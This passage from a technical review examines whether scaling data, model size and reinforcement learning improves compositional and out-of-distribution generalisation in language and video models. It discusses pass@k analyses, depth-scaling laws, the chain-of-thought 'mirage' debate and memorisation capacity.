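*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tests video models on puzzles that a program can generate and grade. In one puzzle, the model must produce a video of a coloured dot crossing a maze, picking up a key and then going to the door of the same colour. The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.2, an open video model, on up to 500,000 examples. They then tested it on new layouts of 50 kinds of puzzle from the training data and on 50 kinds that were not in the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score rose from 0.412 to 0.760 on the familiar kinds and from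 0.329 to 0.610 on the unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them grew from 0.083 to 0.150. Both scores levelled off before the training set reached 500,000 examples.

The table gives the errors in both experiments. For the video puzzles, "error" means the distance from a perfect score.

| | In-distribution error | OOD error | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, a tenth of the data | 8.1% | 41.3% | 33.2 | 5 |
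| Letter strings, all the data | 0.7% | 11.1% | 10.5 | 17 |
| Video puzzles, before fine-tuning | 58.8% | 67.1% | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Video puzzles, 500,000 examples | 24.0% | 39.0% | 15.0 | 1.6 |

By the other two measures, the experiments agree. More data reduced OOD error in both, but it reduced in-distribution error by a larger factor, so the ratio rose. The gap in points moved in opposite directions largely because the models started from such different places. The string model soon had almost no errors left to lose on three-step problems, while the video model began by doing badly on everything, which keeps a gap small. (The ratio of 17 is rough, because it rests on about three mistakes in each test of 500 three-step problems.)

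A longer problem also has more steps where a mistake can occur. If mistakes were independent and each step were as reliable as in a three-step problem, 99.3% accuracy on three steps would mean 98.4% on seven. The measured accuracy on seven steps was 88.9%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.7% per step, against 0.2% in the short problems. With a tenth of the data, the rates were 7.3% in the long problems and 2.8% in the short ones. So length itself causes some errors, and the extra data reduced these more slowly than it reduced ordinary mistakes. One possible reason is that a long chain can double the letters repeatedly and produce strings much longer than those in training.

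Part of the gap in the video suite existed before fine-tuning, when Wan2.2 already scored 8 points lower on the unfamiliar kinds of puzzle than on the familiar ones. People don't find the unfamiliar kinds harder, scoring 0.988 on them and 0.960 on the familiar kinds. Fine-tuning raised the model's score by 0.348 on the familiar kinds and 0.281 on the unfamiliar kinds, so about four fifths of the improvement carried over to kinds absent from the training data.

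That is a lot of transfer, but some of it may not come from better reasoning. The original model often altered the background or the identity of objects when it was supposed to move them. The fine-tuned model had learned to leave the rest of the scene alone, which helps with almost any puzzle. The extra examples also came from the same kinds of puzzle as before, so the experiment tests the effect of more data but not of more variety. The paper suggests adding new kinds of puzzle.

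### More varied examples

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of more training pictures from the effect of more combinations. They trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as shape and colour, and kept some combinations for the test. Four shapes and four colours, for example, make 16 combinations. If each shape appears in two colours during training, the model sees eight combinations and the other eight are new. Researchers can then add more pictures of the first eight or a ninth combination.

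Adding more pictures helped little when each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination. Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy on new combinations was 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. However, this setting was very hard because the training data left the meaning of the labels ambiguous. If every square is red and every circle is blue, the model can't determine from the data whether the label "square" refers to the shape or the colour, and adding more red squares doesn't resolve this.

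Accuracy rose sharply as training covered more of the combinations. When training covered less than a tenth of them, the models did no better than chance on the rest. With between a quarter and three quarters, they reached 60–80%, and above that they passed 90% on most of the datasets. In a related test, Uselis and colleagues found that increasing the number of possible values also helped, even with the number of pictures fixed.

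They also looked at how the networks represented the pictures. In the networks that coped best with new combinations, the list of numbers for a red square was close to a sum of one list for "red" and another for "square". A classifier can exploit this, because it can work out what a blue circle should look like without having seen one:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues proved that when representations add up exactly in this way, and the lists for the separate values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. But the networks developed a strongly additive structure only after being trained on most of the combinations, which left few to generalise to. Ordinary data cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of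 a noun and an adjective never occur.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a more encouraging result with abstract tasks. They made each task by choosing a few modules from a fixed set, each a table of numbers, and adding the tables together to get the weights of a small network. The model was given an input and a description of the chosen modules, and had to reproduce that network's output. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and more than 900,000 ways to choose six out of 32. The number of training tasks the model needed to handle new ones almost perfectly grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the share of combinations it had to see fell. A general method would need this share to fall in order to cover a very large space of tasks.

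The result depends on which combinations of modules the training data include. A model can't learn a module that never appears, and the modules that do appear also have to be connected. Suppose modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16. Then several different sets of modules can produce the same training data but give different answers when a task mixes the two groups, so no learner of any size could tell which answer is right. Redhardt and colleagues found that missing modules and unconnected groups each worsened results. Results also fell when some modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few were very common.

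Changing the form of the data can matter as much as adding to it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained a model like GPT-2 from scratch on linked facts, such as "Ana's mother is Ewa" and "Ewa's employer is the bank". The model had to answer two-step questions in one pass, such as who employs Ana's mother, using facts that had appeared in training only on their own. With the original data, accuracy on these questions stayed near zero. When the researchers changed the data so that single facts also appeared in the positions they would have in a two-step question, accuracy rose late in training and eventually reached 100%.

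Fine-tuning experiments with larger models support the same conclusion. *CompoWorld* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on 1,000 records of an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. In one version, each record came from a single software environment. In the other, the researchers joined environments together, keeping the total number of environments the same. Training on the joined environments raised the score from 9.6 to 17.5 on a banking test and from 12.8 to 33.3 on a test of office automation. Training on separate environments left the model slightly worse than before on two of the tests. The joined environments were also more complex, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

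Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced some three-step problems with five-step ones, while keeping the total number of steps at about 5,000. Accuracy on nine-step problems rose from 79.3% to 90.4%, although the five-step problems used at most two different operations. Part of the gain comes from making the training data more similar to the test problems. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) attributes the large variation between results in this field to how well the training combinations cover the modules and whether different combinations are equivalent.

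These findings fit the compression argument, which depends on the number of distinct examples, but they count against the expectation that more text of the same kind will close the capability gaps.

### Larger models

When the training tasks were varied enough, Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently did better on new combinations, even though they had more room to memorise. They proved that a network can approximate every task in the family to any desired accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Storing each task separately would take exponentially more neurons. This is the compression argument in a setting where the quantities can be calculated. They acknowledge that the proof shows that a general solution exists, but not that training will find it.

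Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, got the opposite result by training models of different sizes on every addition and subtraction of two single digits except the four that involve both a 5 and a 7. Their smallest model, with 1,460 parameters, solved the four missing problems in all 40 attempts. Models with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters learned every training problem but failed all 40 attempts at the missing ones. Training the largest model 50 times as long, for 1.5 million rounds, didn't change this.

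The experiment is a useful warning that extra parameters can make generalisation worse when the dataset is small and stays the same, but it is too little evidence to conclude that small models reason and big ones don't. There were only 196 training problems, and a table of all their answers takes fewer than 850 bits, so the larger models were under little pressure to find a rule. The small model hadn't learned to add, either. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those it already knew, it got none of the additions right and under 5% of the subtractions. When Barron and White added 50 sentences about capital cities to the training data, the small model failed on the missing sums as well.

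Model size may also affect some kinds of reasoning differently from others. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares composition with analogy in an artificial world that resembles two families with different members but the same relationships. In the composition test, the model has learned how Ana is related to Ben and how Ben is related to Carl, and has to work out how Ana is related to Carl. In the analogy test, it has learned that Ana corresponds to Xenia and Ben to Yusuf, and has to work out Carl's counterpart from his place in the family.

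Composition improved steadily as the models grew. Analogy appeared later in training and didn't follow size in any simple way. Models with a width of 64 (how many numbers represent each token) almost never managed it, those with 128 or 256 often did, and at 512 it became harder again. Deeper models also did worse, but they performed well once the researchers tried other learning rates. The deeper models therefore probably failed because of their training settings, not their size, and the same might be true of the wider ones. The test was also very small. By the paper's definitions, the standard set-up has ten pairs of counterparts, so holding out a tenth leaves one pair to test in each run.

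The results of the analogy experiments depended heavily on the data and the training settings. Models never learned analogy when there were only 100 different relations, presumably because too many members of a family then looked alike. With 1,000 relations, some models learned it and later lost it. Strong weight decay, a common technique that pushes parameters towards zero, prevented models from learning analogy but not composition. Anyone who enlarges a model without retuning its training could easily mistake such effects for a limit on what scaling can achieve.

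### The dispute over a "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, drew a much harsher conclusion about models that write out their steps. They trained transformers from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The two operations make four two-step combinations. The researchers trained the models on three of these and tested them on the fourth. The models solved every problem that used a familiar combination, but 0.01% of those that used the new one.

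For example, the combination missing from training might be moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but nearly always gave the wrong answer, because they followed the most similar combination from training. After training on strings of four letters, they also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

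Model size made little difference to Zhao and colleagues' results, which were similar from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and showed the same trends in fine-tuned pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion. They concluded that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from memorised or interpolated patterns. But they also found that a model quickly learned a missing combination when about 15 in every 100,000 examples contained it. They take this as more evidence that models depend on similar examples, though it could equally mean that the models had already learned nearly everything they needed.

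The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that we can't learn anything about reasoning from a model of about 600,000 parameters, because reasoning became practical only in much larger models. The tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters partly answer this. He also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has gone wrong. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about models that do both. Finally, he objects that people also do badly outside their field and that the paper never compares the models with them. That is a fair criticism of the word "mirage", but it doesn't explain the result, because a person who could move one letter to the end would have no trouble doing it twice.

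The lack of variety is a more serious weakness. When a model has seen only three combinations, learning three separate procedures fits the data equally well, so training does little to favor learning them as combinations. The experiments on variety suggest that results here would be poor, whatever the model's size.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which in simplified form says:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

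B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If none of the test combinations appear in training, the distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1. The theorem's upper bound on the error is then above 2B. Every model meets that bound, including one that solves every problem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the failures.

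Liang and colleagues get a more informative result by looking at single steps:

error on the whole problem ≤ c × (sum of the errors on the single steps)

The constant c depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps. The proof uses the fact that a final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, and that the model continues from correct intermediate results until its first mistake. If those results resemble the ones in training, each step is in-distribution, even when the whole problem is new. If they don't, the theorem must include an extra term for the difference, and that term may be large.

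Their experiments show that this can work in practice. They left one operation at a time out of all the longer training problems, so the model trained on it only by itself. The model still solved between 77% and 93% of seven-step problems, depending on the operation. That is far above 0.01%, but the experiments differ in several ways. Qwen3-4B was already pretrained, it learned five operations instead of two, and it wrote down the current string and the remaining operations at every step. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

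Other comparisons show that writing out the steps helps models a great deal with unfamiliar problems. Without written steps, a model that Liang and colleagues trained on three-step problems solved 76% of new three-step problems but only 11% of seven-step ones. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained models with and without written steps and tested both on problems unlike those in their training data. On one sorting task, the model that wrote its steps got 92% right and the model that didn't got 18%. On a task that required linking facts, the model without steps failed completely, while the other did well after only 3,000 rounds of training. Both models failed on another task, however the researchers presented the steps. Written steps therefore make it much easier for models to combine known operations, as the theorems on what a transformer can compute in one pass would suggest, but they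 don't guarantee success.

### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Barron and White's largest has 10.6 million parameters, while Chinchilla, from 2022, has more than 6,000 times as many. The increases in data are also modest, fourfold for Uselis and colleagues and tenfold for Liang and colleagues. A trend over such a range may become steeper or flatter at larger scales.

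A small model also lacks the varied text that a frontier model learns from. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains small transformers from scratch on one task at a time. It counts a task as solved at a longer input size only if a single trained model is at least roughly 90% accurate at every size up to that one. This is a strict test of what a transformer can learn from examples of that task alone. A large language model has much the same architecture, but it may have learned useful methods in pretraining, and its developers may also have trained it to check its work. So a small model's failure doesn't show that a frontier model will fail.

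Success on an artificial task doesn't automatically carry over to real-world problems either. Researchers have a complete list of an artificial task's parts and can make sure that training covers and connects them, but nobody has such a list for mathematics or law. Redhardt and colleagues consider it an open question which real-world data would be sufficient, because the process that generates that data is mostly unknown.

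Even creating a known shift between training and test data is hard with natural problems. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. The model scored 79.2% when the training problems were selected at random, and between 78.6% and 79.5% when they were selected to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answers. The model might generalise well, but the shift may also have been too small to matter, since the training problems were still closely related to the test and the model had scored 64% before any fine-tuning.

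Most of these experiments also give the model instructions. The string problems list the operations, and Redhardt and colleagues specify the modules, sometimes through examples. Someone with an unfamiliar problem in mathematics usually has to find out which methods apply, and may need to use one in a new way. The video suite, with its new kinds of puzzle, comes closest to testing whether a model can find a method itself, but a prompt still explains the task.

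One way to connect small models with large ones is to look for the same internal structure in both. In Minegishi and colleagues' small models, the representations of counterparts moved closer together during training, shortly before the models began to solve analogies. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, counterparts moved closer together from layer to layer, and the correct answer became more probable at about the same point. Uselis and colleagues found a partly additive structure in large pretrained vision models. These models did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved with more varied examples. Redhardt and colleagues found that four image generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a simple decoder could recover from the generators' internal activity. These are mostly correlations. To show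 that the structure produces the ability, researchers would have to alter it inside a large model and see whether the ability changes.

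## Experiments with reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the correct answers or worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at problems, and developers spend a growing share of training compute on this. Researchers disagree about whether RL can build new abilities out of old ones or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. More RL might help a great deal with problems that are out of a model's reach if it can build new abilities, but it won't help with them if it only improves reliability.

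### How RL with checkable rewards works

The usual method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a programming task with tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits this automatic checking with making the training scale, because developers don't have to train a second model to judge the answers. One round of training has four steps:

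1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It usually ignores the working.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
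4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in the other attempts less probable.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although the hardest problems are the ones it most needs to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

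### The pass@k test

To find out whether RL brings new problems within reach, researchers compare a model before and after training while allowing both versions many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

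pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. RL has raised pass@1 from 5% to 54%. But the base model is ahead from 18 attempts per problem onwards, and with 100 attempts it reaches 99%, compared with 60% for the trained model. In this example, RL makes the model much more useful but leaves it unable to solve four problems it could sometimes solve before.

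Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

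With so many attempts, a model can guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems.

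Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised accuracy at every number of attempts. So the small model could learn to solve more problems, but RL on its own attempts hadn't taught it to. Cai and colleagues got a similar result with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds in which the model trained on a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems at or slightly beyond the edge of its ability, and then underwent RL. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

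Pass@k is a good measure of which problems are within a model's reach, but a poor measure of whether the model has learned a new method. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will usually all fail, just as they would on an impossible problem. Pass@k can also rise because the model makes fewer errors in steps it already knows, which matters most on long problems. At 80% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps about twice in ten billion attempts, while at 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time. RL could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new step.

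### Longer training and more attempts

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles, with 16 attempts per problem. The model had stopped improving, and further training of the same kind made it worse at mathematics. It began to improve again when they raised the attempts per problem to 512.

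Their explanation also suggests why pass@256 can fall. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so when training makes one solution more probable, other outputs become less probable. Some of these may be correct solutions that the model did not produce in that round. A solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a single update in a simplified model, the possible harm from missing solutions shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

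*BroRL* also reports that larger groups of attempts used the hardware more efficiently and led to more progress in the same training time. RL has therefore not necessarily reached its limit when additional training steps stop helping. But a modest increase in group size may not be enough. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 to 32 attempts, the base model still overtook the trained one. The *BroRL* results are scores on standard benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about problems unlike the training data.

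### Teaching models to combine known skills

Stronger evidence that RL can add abilities comes from artificial tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. They then trained it with RL on problems that applied one function after another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two functions, which were absent from the RL data. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

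However, the RL problems had to include combinations. In a blog post on the experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained by RL only on single functions got very good at them but still couldn't combine them. They also argue that the negative pass@k results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well, which leaves RL little to add.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes the same asymmetry for operations on data structures, such as list insertions and deletions. RL on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while RL on whole sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations. The models trained on inputs of length 5 to 10, and their accuracy fell as test inputs grew to length 30. The drop was sharpest on a task that required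 solving several branches and then merging the results. Models trained with RL still did better on the longer problems than models fine-tuned on worked examples.

The approach also works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one is needed to solve the other. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 14-billion-parameter model trained without the pairs solved 70%, so on this test, changing the training problems raised the score about as much as making the model more than three times as large.

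Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, give a more sceptical account. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with 11 numbers relabelled as arbitrary symbols, so that it couldn't rely on ordinary sums from pretraining. Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model saw solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or a mixture of both. It then had RL on longer problems of six to nine steps, with these results on new problems of that length:

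| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both strategies mainly learned which one to use for which problem. After RL, the forwards-only model solved 99% of the problems that suit its strategy and 11% of the others, and it never discovered the missing strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used RL on chains of three to five linked problems. This helped only if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, which they acknowledge is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the RL here started with chains of three, and a model that had never seen a chain may have failed those every time.

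In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this idea about difficulty directly. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. On problems within the original range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could still sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. The gains reached 42 points when the difficulty was right, and disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard. Some of the improvement may come from the model carrying out each step more reliably, since the longer problems use the same operations.

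Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When at most 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it, even though half of the RL problems used that setting. When 1% of the pretraining data used it, all in the simplest problems with only two operations, RL succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations. The model was very small, and frontier models have seen far more settings, but the result suggests that pretraining determines where RL can get started.

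Some new combinations are also harder than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models handled more numbers than in training and found expressions with structures they hadn't seen. They mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

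RL has done worst where a problem needs a new kind of solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills became good at each but rarely combined them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. They passed 60–70% of tests that combined features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, but almost none that involved qualitatively new behaviour, such as perfectly periodic motion. The paper suggests that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

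### The depth limit

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much RL a model needs to reach a given depth of reasoning, and how far beyond that depth its ability extends. It used logic puzzles with invented words, which a program can generate in any quantity. A puzzle might state that Mia is a zorb, that every zorb is a plim and that no plim is a dax. It follows in two steps that Mia is not a dax, so the depth is 2. The model has to choose which of four statements follows from the facts. Each wrong statement has a similar proof behind it, but with one fact or rule removed or reversed, so the model can't easily spot the right answer without looking for a proof.

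For each depth D, Wang and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on puzzles with depths from 1 to D until it solved 90% of new puzzles from the same range. The number of training steps, T, followed a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ depended on the kind of logic. With only "if–then" rules it was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice as many training steps. Adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" raised it to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as many. If that power law continued to hold, ten times the depth would take about 400 times as many steps. This growth is steep, but an exponential curve, in which each extra level of depth multiplies the number of steps by the same factor, fitted the results less well. Compute probably grows faster than the number of steps, because deeper puzzles tend to need longer attempts.

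The exponent also depended on the depth of the training puzzles and their order. In the logic with "if–then" and "and", it was 2.36 when the model trained only on puzzles of the greatest depth, 1.70 with all depths mixed, and 1.33 when training began with shallow puzzles and gradually moved to deeper ones. This fits how RL works, since a model that starts with puzzles it can't solve gets few rewards.

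Wang and colleagues then tested the models on puzzles deeper than any in their training, using the richest logic. Training on deeper puzzles consistently increased the depth a model could handle, roughly in proportion to the training depth. But accuracy fell as the puzzles got deeper, and at about three times the training depth it approached the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Accuracy fell in nearly the same way for the models trained to depths of 12 and 14 when depth was measured as a multiple of training depth.

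Whether more RL closes this gap depends on whether the goal is to solve puzzles of a fixed depth or puzzles a fixed number of times deeper than those in training. If the goal is depth 30, for example, a developer can train on progressively deeper puzzles until depth 30 is no longer out-of-distribution (OOD). But on puzzles three times as deep as those in training, the best models still did little better than guessing.

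Accumulating mistakes probably don't explain the whole decline. If a model solved 90% of puzzles at one depth, made mistakes at a constant rate and needed three times as many steps at three times the depth, it would still solve about 73% (0.9³). The estimate is rough because the 90% is an average that includes shallow puzzles, and proofs with branches can grow faster than their depth. Still, a fall to chance accuracy suggests that individual steps also become less reliable beyond the training range, as they did in the supervised experiments with letter strings.

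Training on the puzzles also improved the model's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. With the richest logic, the score rose from 49.4% to 60.1% and was still rising when training ended, while with the simplest logic it levelled off at about 52%. After about 100 steps, the gain was 6.3 points with the richest logic and 2.3 with the simplest, so the gains depended on the puzzles' content as well as the amount of training. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, because the model started in a mode without extended reasoning and developed long chains of thought during RL. But RL with rewards unrelated to correctness didn't produce the same gains.

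### Longer reasoning during training

Developers usually limit how many tokens a model may write in each attempt during RL. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, varied this limit while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations. They tested it on new polynomial equations and on arithmetic expressions with mixed operations, which were not in the RL data. Accuracy on the polynomials stopped improving at a limit of 256 tokens, but accuracy on the expressions kept rising up to the largest limit, 4,096, so a developer who tested only on polynomials would have set the limit too low.

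The models trained with low limits appear to have learned a shortcut. Their rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as their attempts suddenly became shorter. They ended up giving answers with little working, which was good enough for the polynomials but carried over less well to the expressions. With a limit of 4,096, the attempts grew longer throughout training.

Xue and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why repeating a step can help. Suppose a rule moves A to B, B to C and C back to A, and the training data show the moves from A and B but not the one from C. A model that can store any table may send C anywhere. If the model must instead produce each move by applying one fixed step four times, it can't send C to B, because B and C would then swap places. The step would have to either swap them or leave them alone, and doing either four times returns both to where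 they started. C can't stay where it is either, because no step that produces the two known moves can send both B and C to C. Only the correct move, from C to A, is left. This depends on the number of repetitions, since with five the swap is possible again.

An experiment with a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, had a similar result. Accuracy on problems like those in training was close to 100% after about two loops, while accuracy on a kind left out of training kept rising until about 44 loops. Xue and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, and some shortcuts may survive longer reasoning. The arithmetic in the language-model experiment was also unfamiliar only relative to the RL data, since pretraining had surely covered it.

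### More RL compute or more time to answer

These results suggest that how much additional RL compute helps with unfamiliar problems depends on how developers use it. More training steps on problems that the model already solves occasionally will mostly raise pass@1. To extend the range of problems it can solve, developers need to train it on problems just beyond those it solves reliably, and replace them as it improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts. Each round of training can then make the next set of problems learnable. Developers may run out of suitable problems before they run out of compute, especially in fields where no program can check the answers.

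Compute can also be used to give a finished model more attempts at each problem, and pass@k measures how much this helps. The base model in the earlier example solves 99% of its problems within 100 attempts, but someone has to pick out the correct answer. In programming, tests can often do this. In most other work nobody can check 100 answers, so a model that is right 54% of the time on its first attempt is far more useful than one that is right 5% of the time. RL can therefore be worthwhile even where Yue and colleagues are right that it adds no new abilities. However, when the chance of success is one in a billion, no practical number of attempts will be enough, and the model or its method has to change.

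Allowing a model more tokens at test time doesn't necessarily make up for a low limit during training, either. Xue and colleagues repeated their tests with every model allowed 4,096 tokens, whatever its limit had been during RL. The models trained with low limits still did worse on the unfamiliar problems.

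## Tracing answers back to training data

Experiments with known data mostly use small models or artificial tasks. To study models trained on ordinary text, researchers use those with published pretraining data, chiefly the Pythia and OLMo families. They can search this data for the answer to a test question, phrases from the question, or the same problem in other words. They can then check whether larger models depend on such matches more or less than smaller ones do.

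### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by the number of bits a model saves in encoding a text, as in the compression argument. But a model that has learned English well saves space on any English sentence, including those it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compare it with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of such text:

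unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

"With both models" means using whichever model gives the shorter code. If a sentence with someone's phone number takes 150 bits with the reference model and 110 with the model under test, the model under test has memorised 40 bits about that sentence. If the sentence contains a sum instead, and both models can add, the difference is about zero, so a correct answer doesn't count as memorisation.

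Researchers measured how much a model can hold by training small transformers on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which gave each 64-token sequence 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters holds about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

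Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, measured using made-up facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reach 2 bits when they see each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when they see it 100 times. Capacity therefore depends on the training as well as the model.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of real text. The models memorised until the information in the text exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorisation fell and predictions of new text improved. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than new passages. This is probably because a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

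This supports the compression argument, and larger models are trained on far more data than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would hold about 0.25 trillion bits. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens take up about 4 trillion bits even when compressed using the model's own predictions. That is 16 times as much, so Chinchilla can't have stored most of its training text word for word.

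But the new text in these experiments came from the same collection as the training text, so the results don't show that what a model learns transfers to out-of-distribution problems. The passages may share a general method, or they may share a stock phrase or a template for one kind of problem. The pressure to generalise also doesn't grow if developers multiply parameters and tokens by the same factor, because the data still exceed the model's memory by the same ratio.

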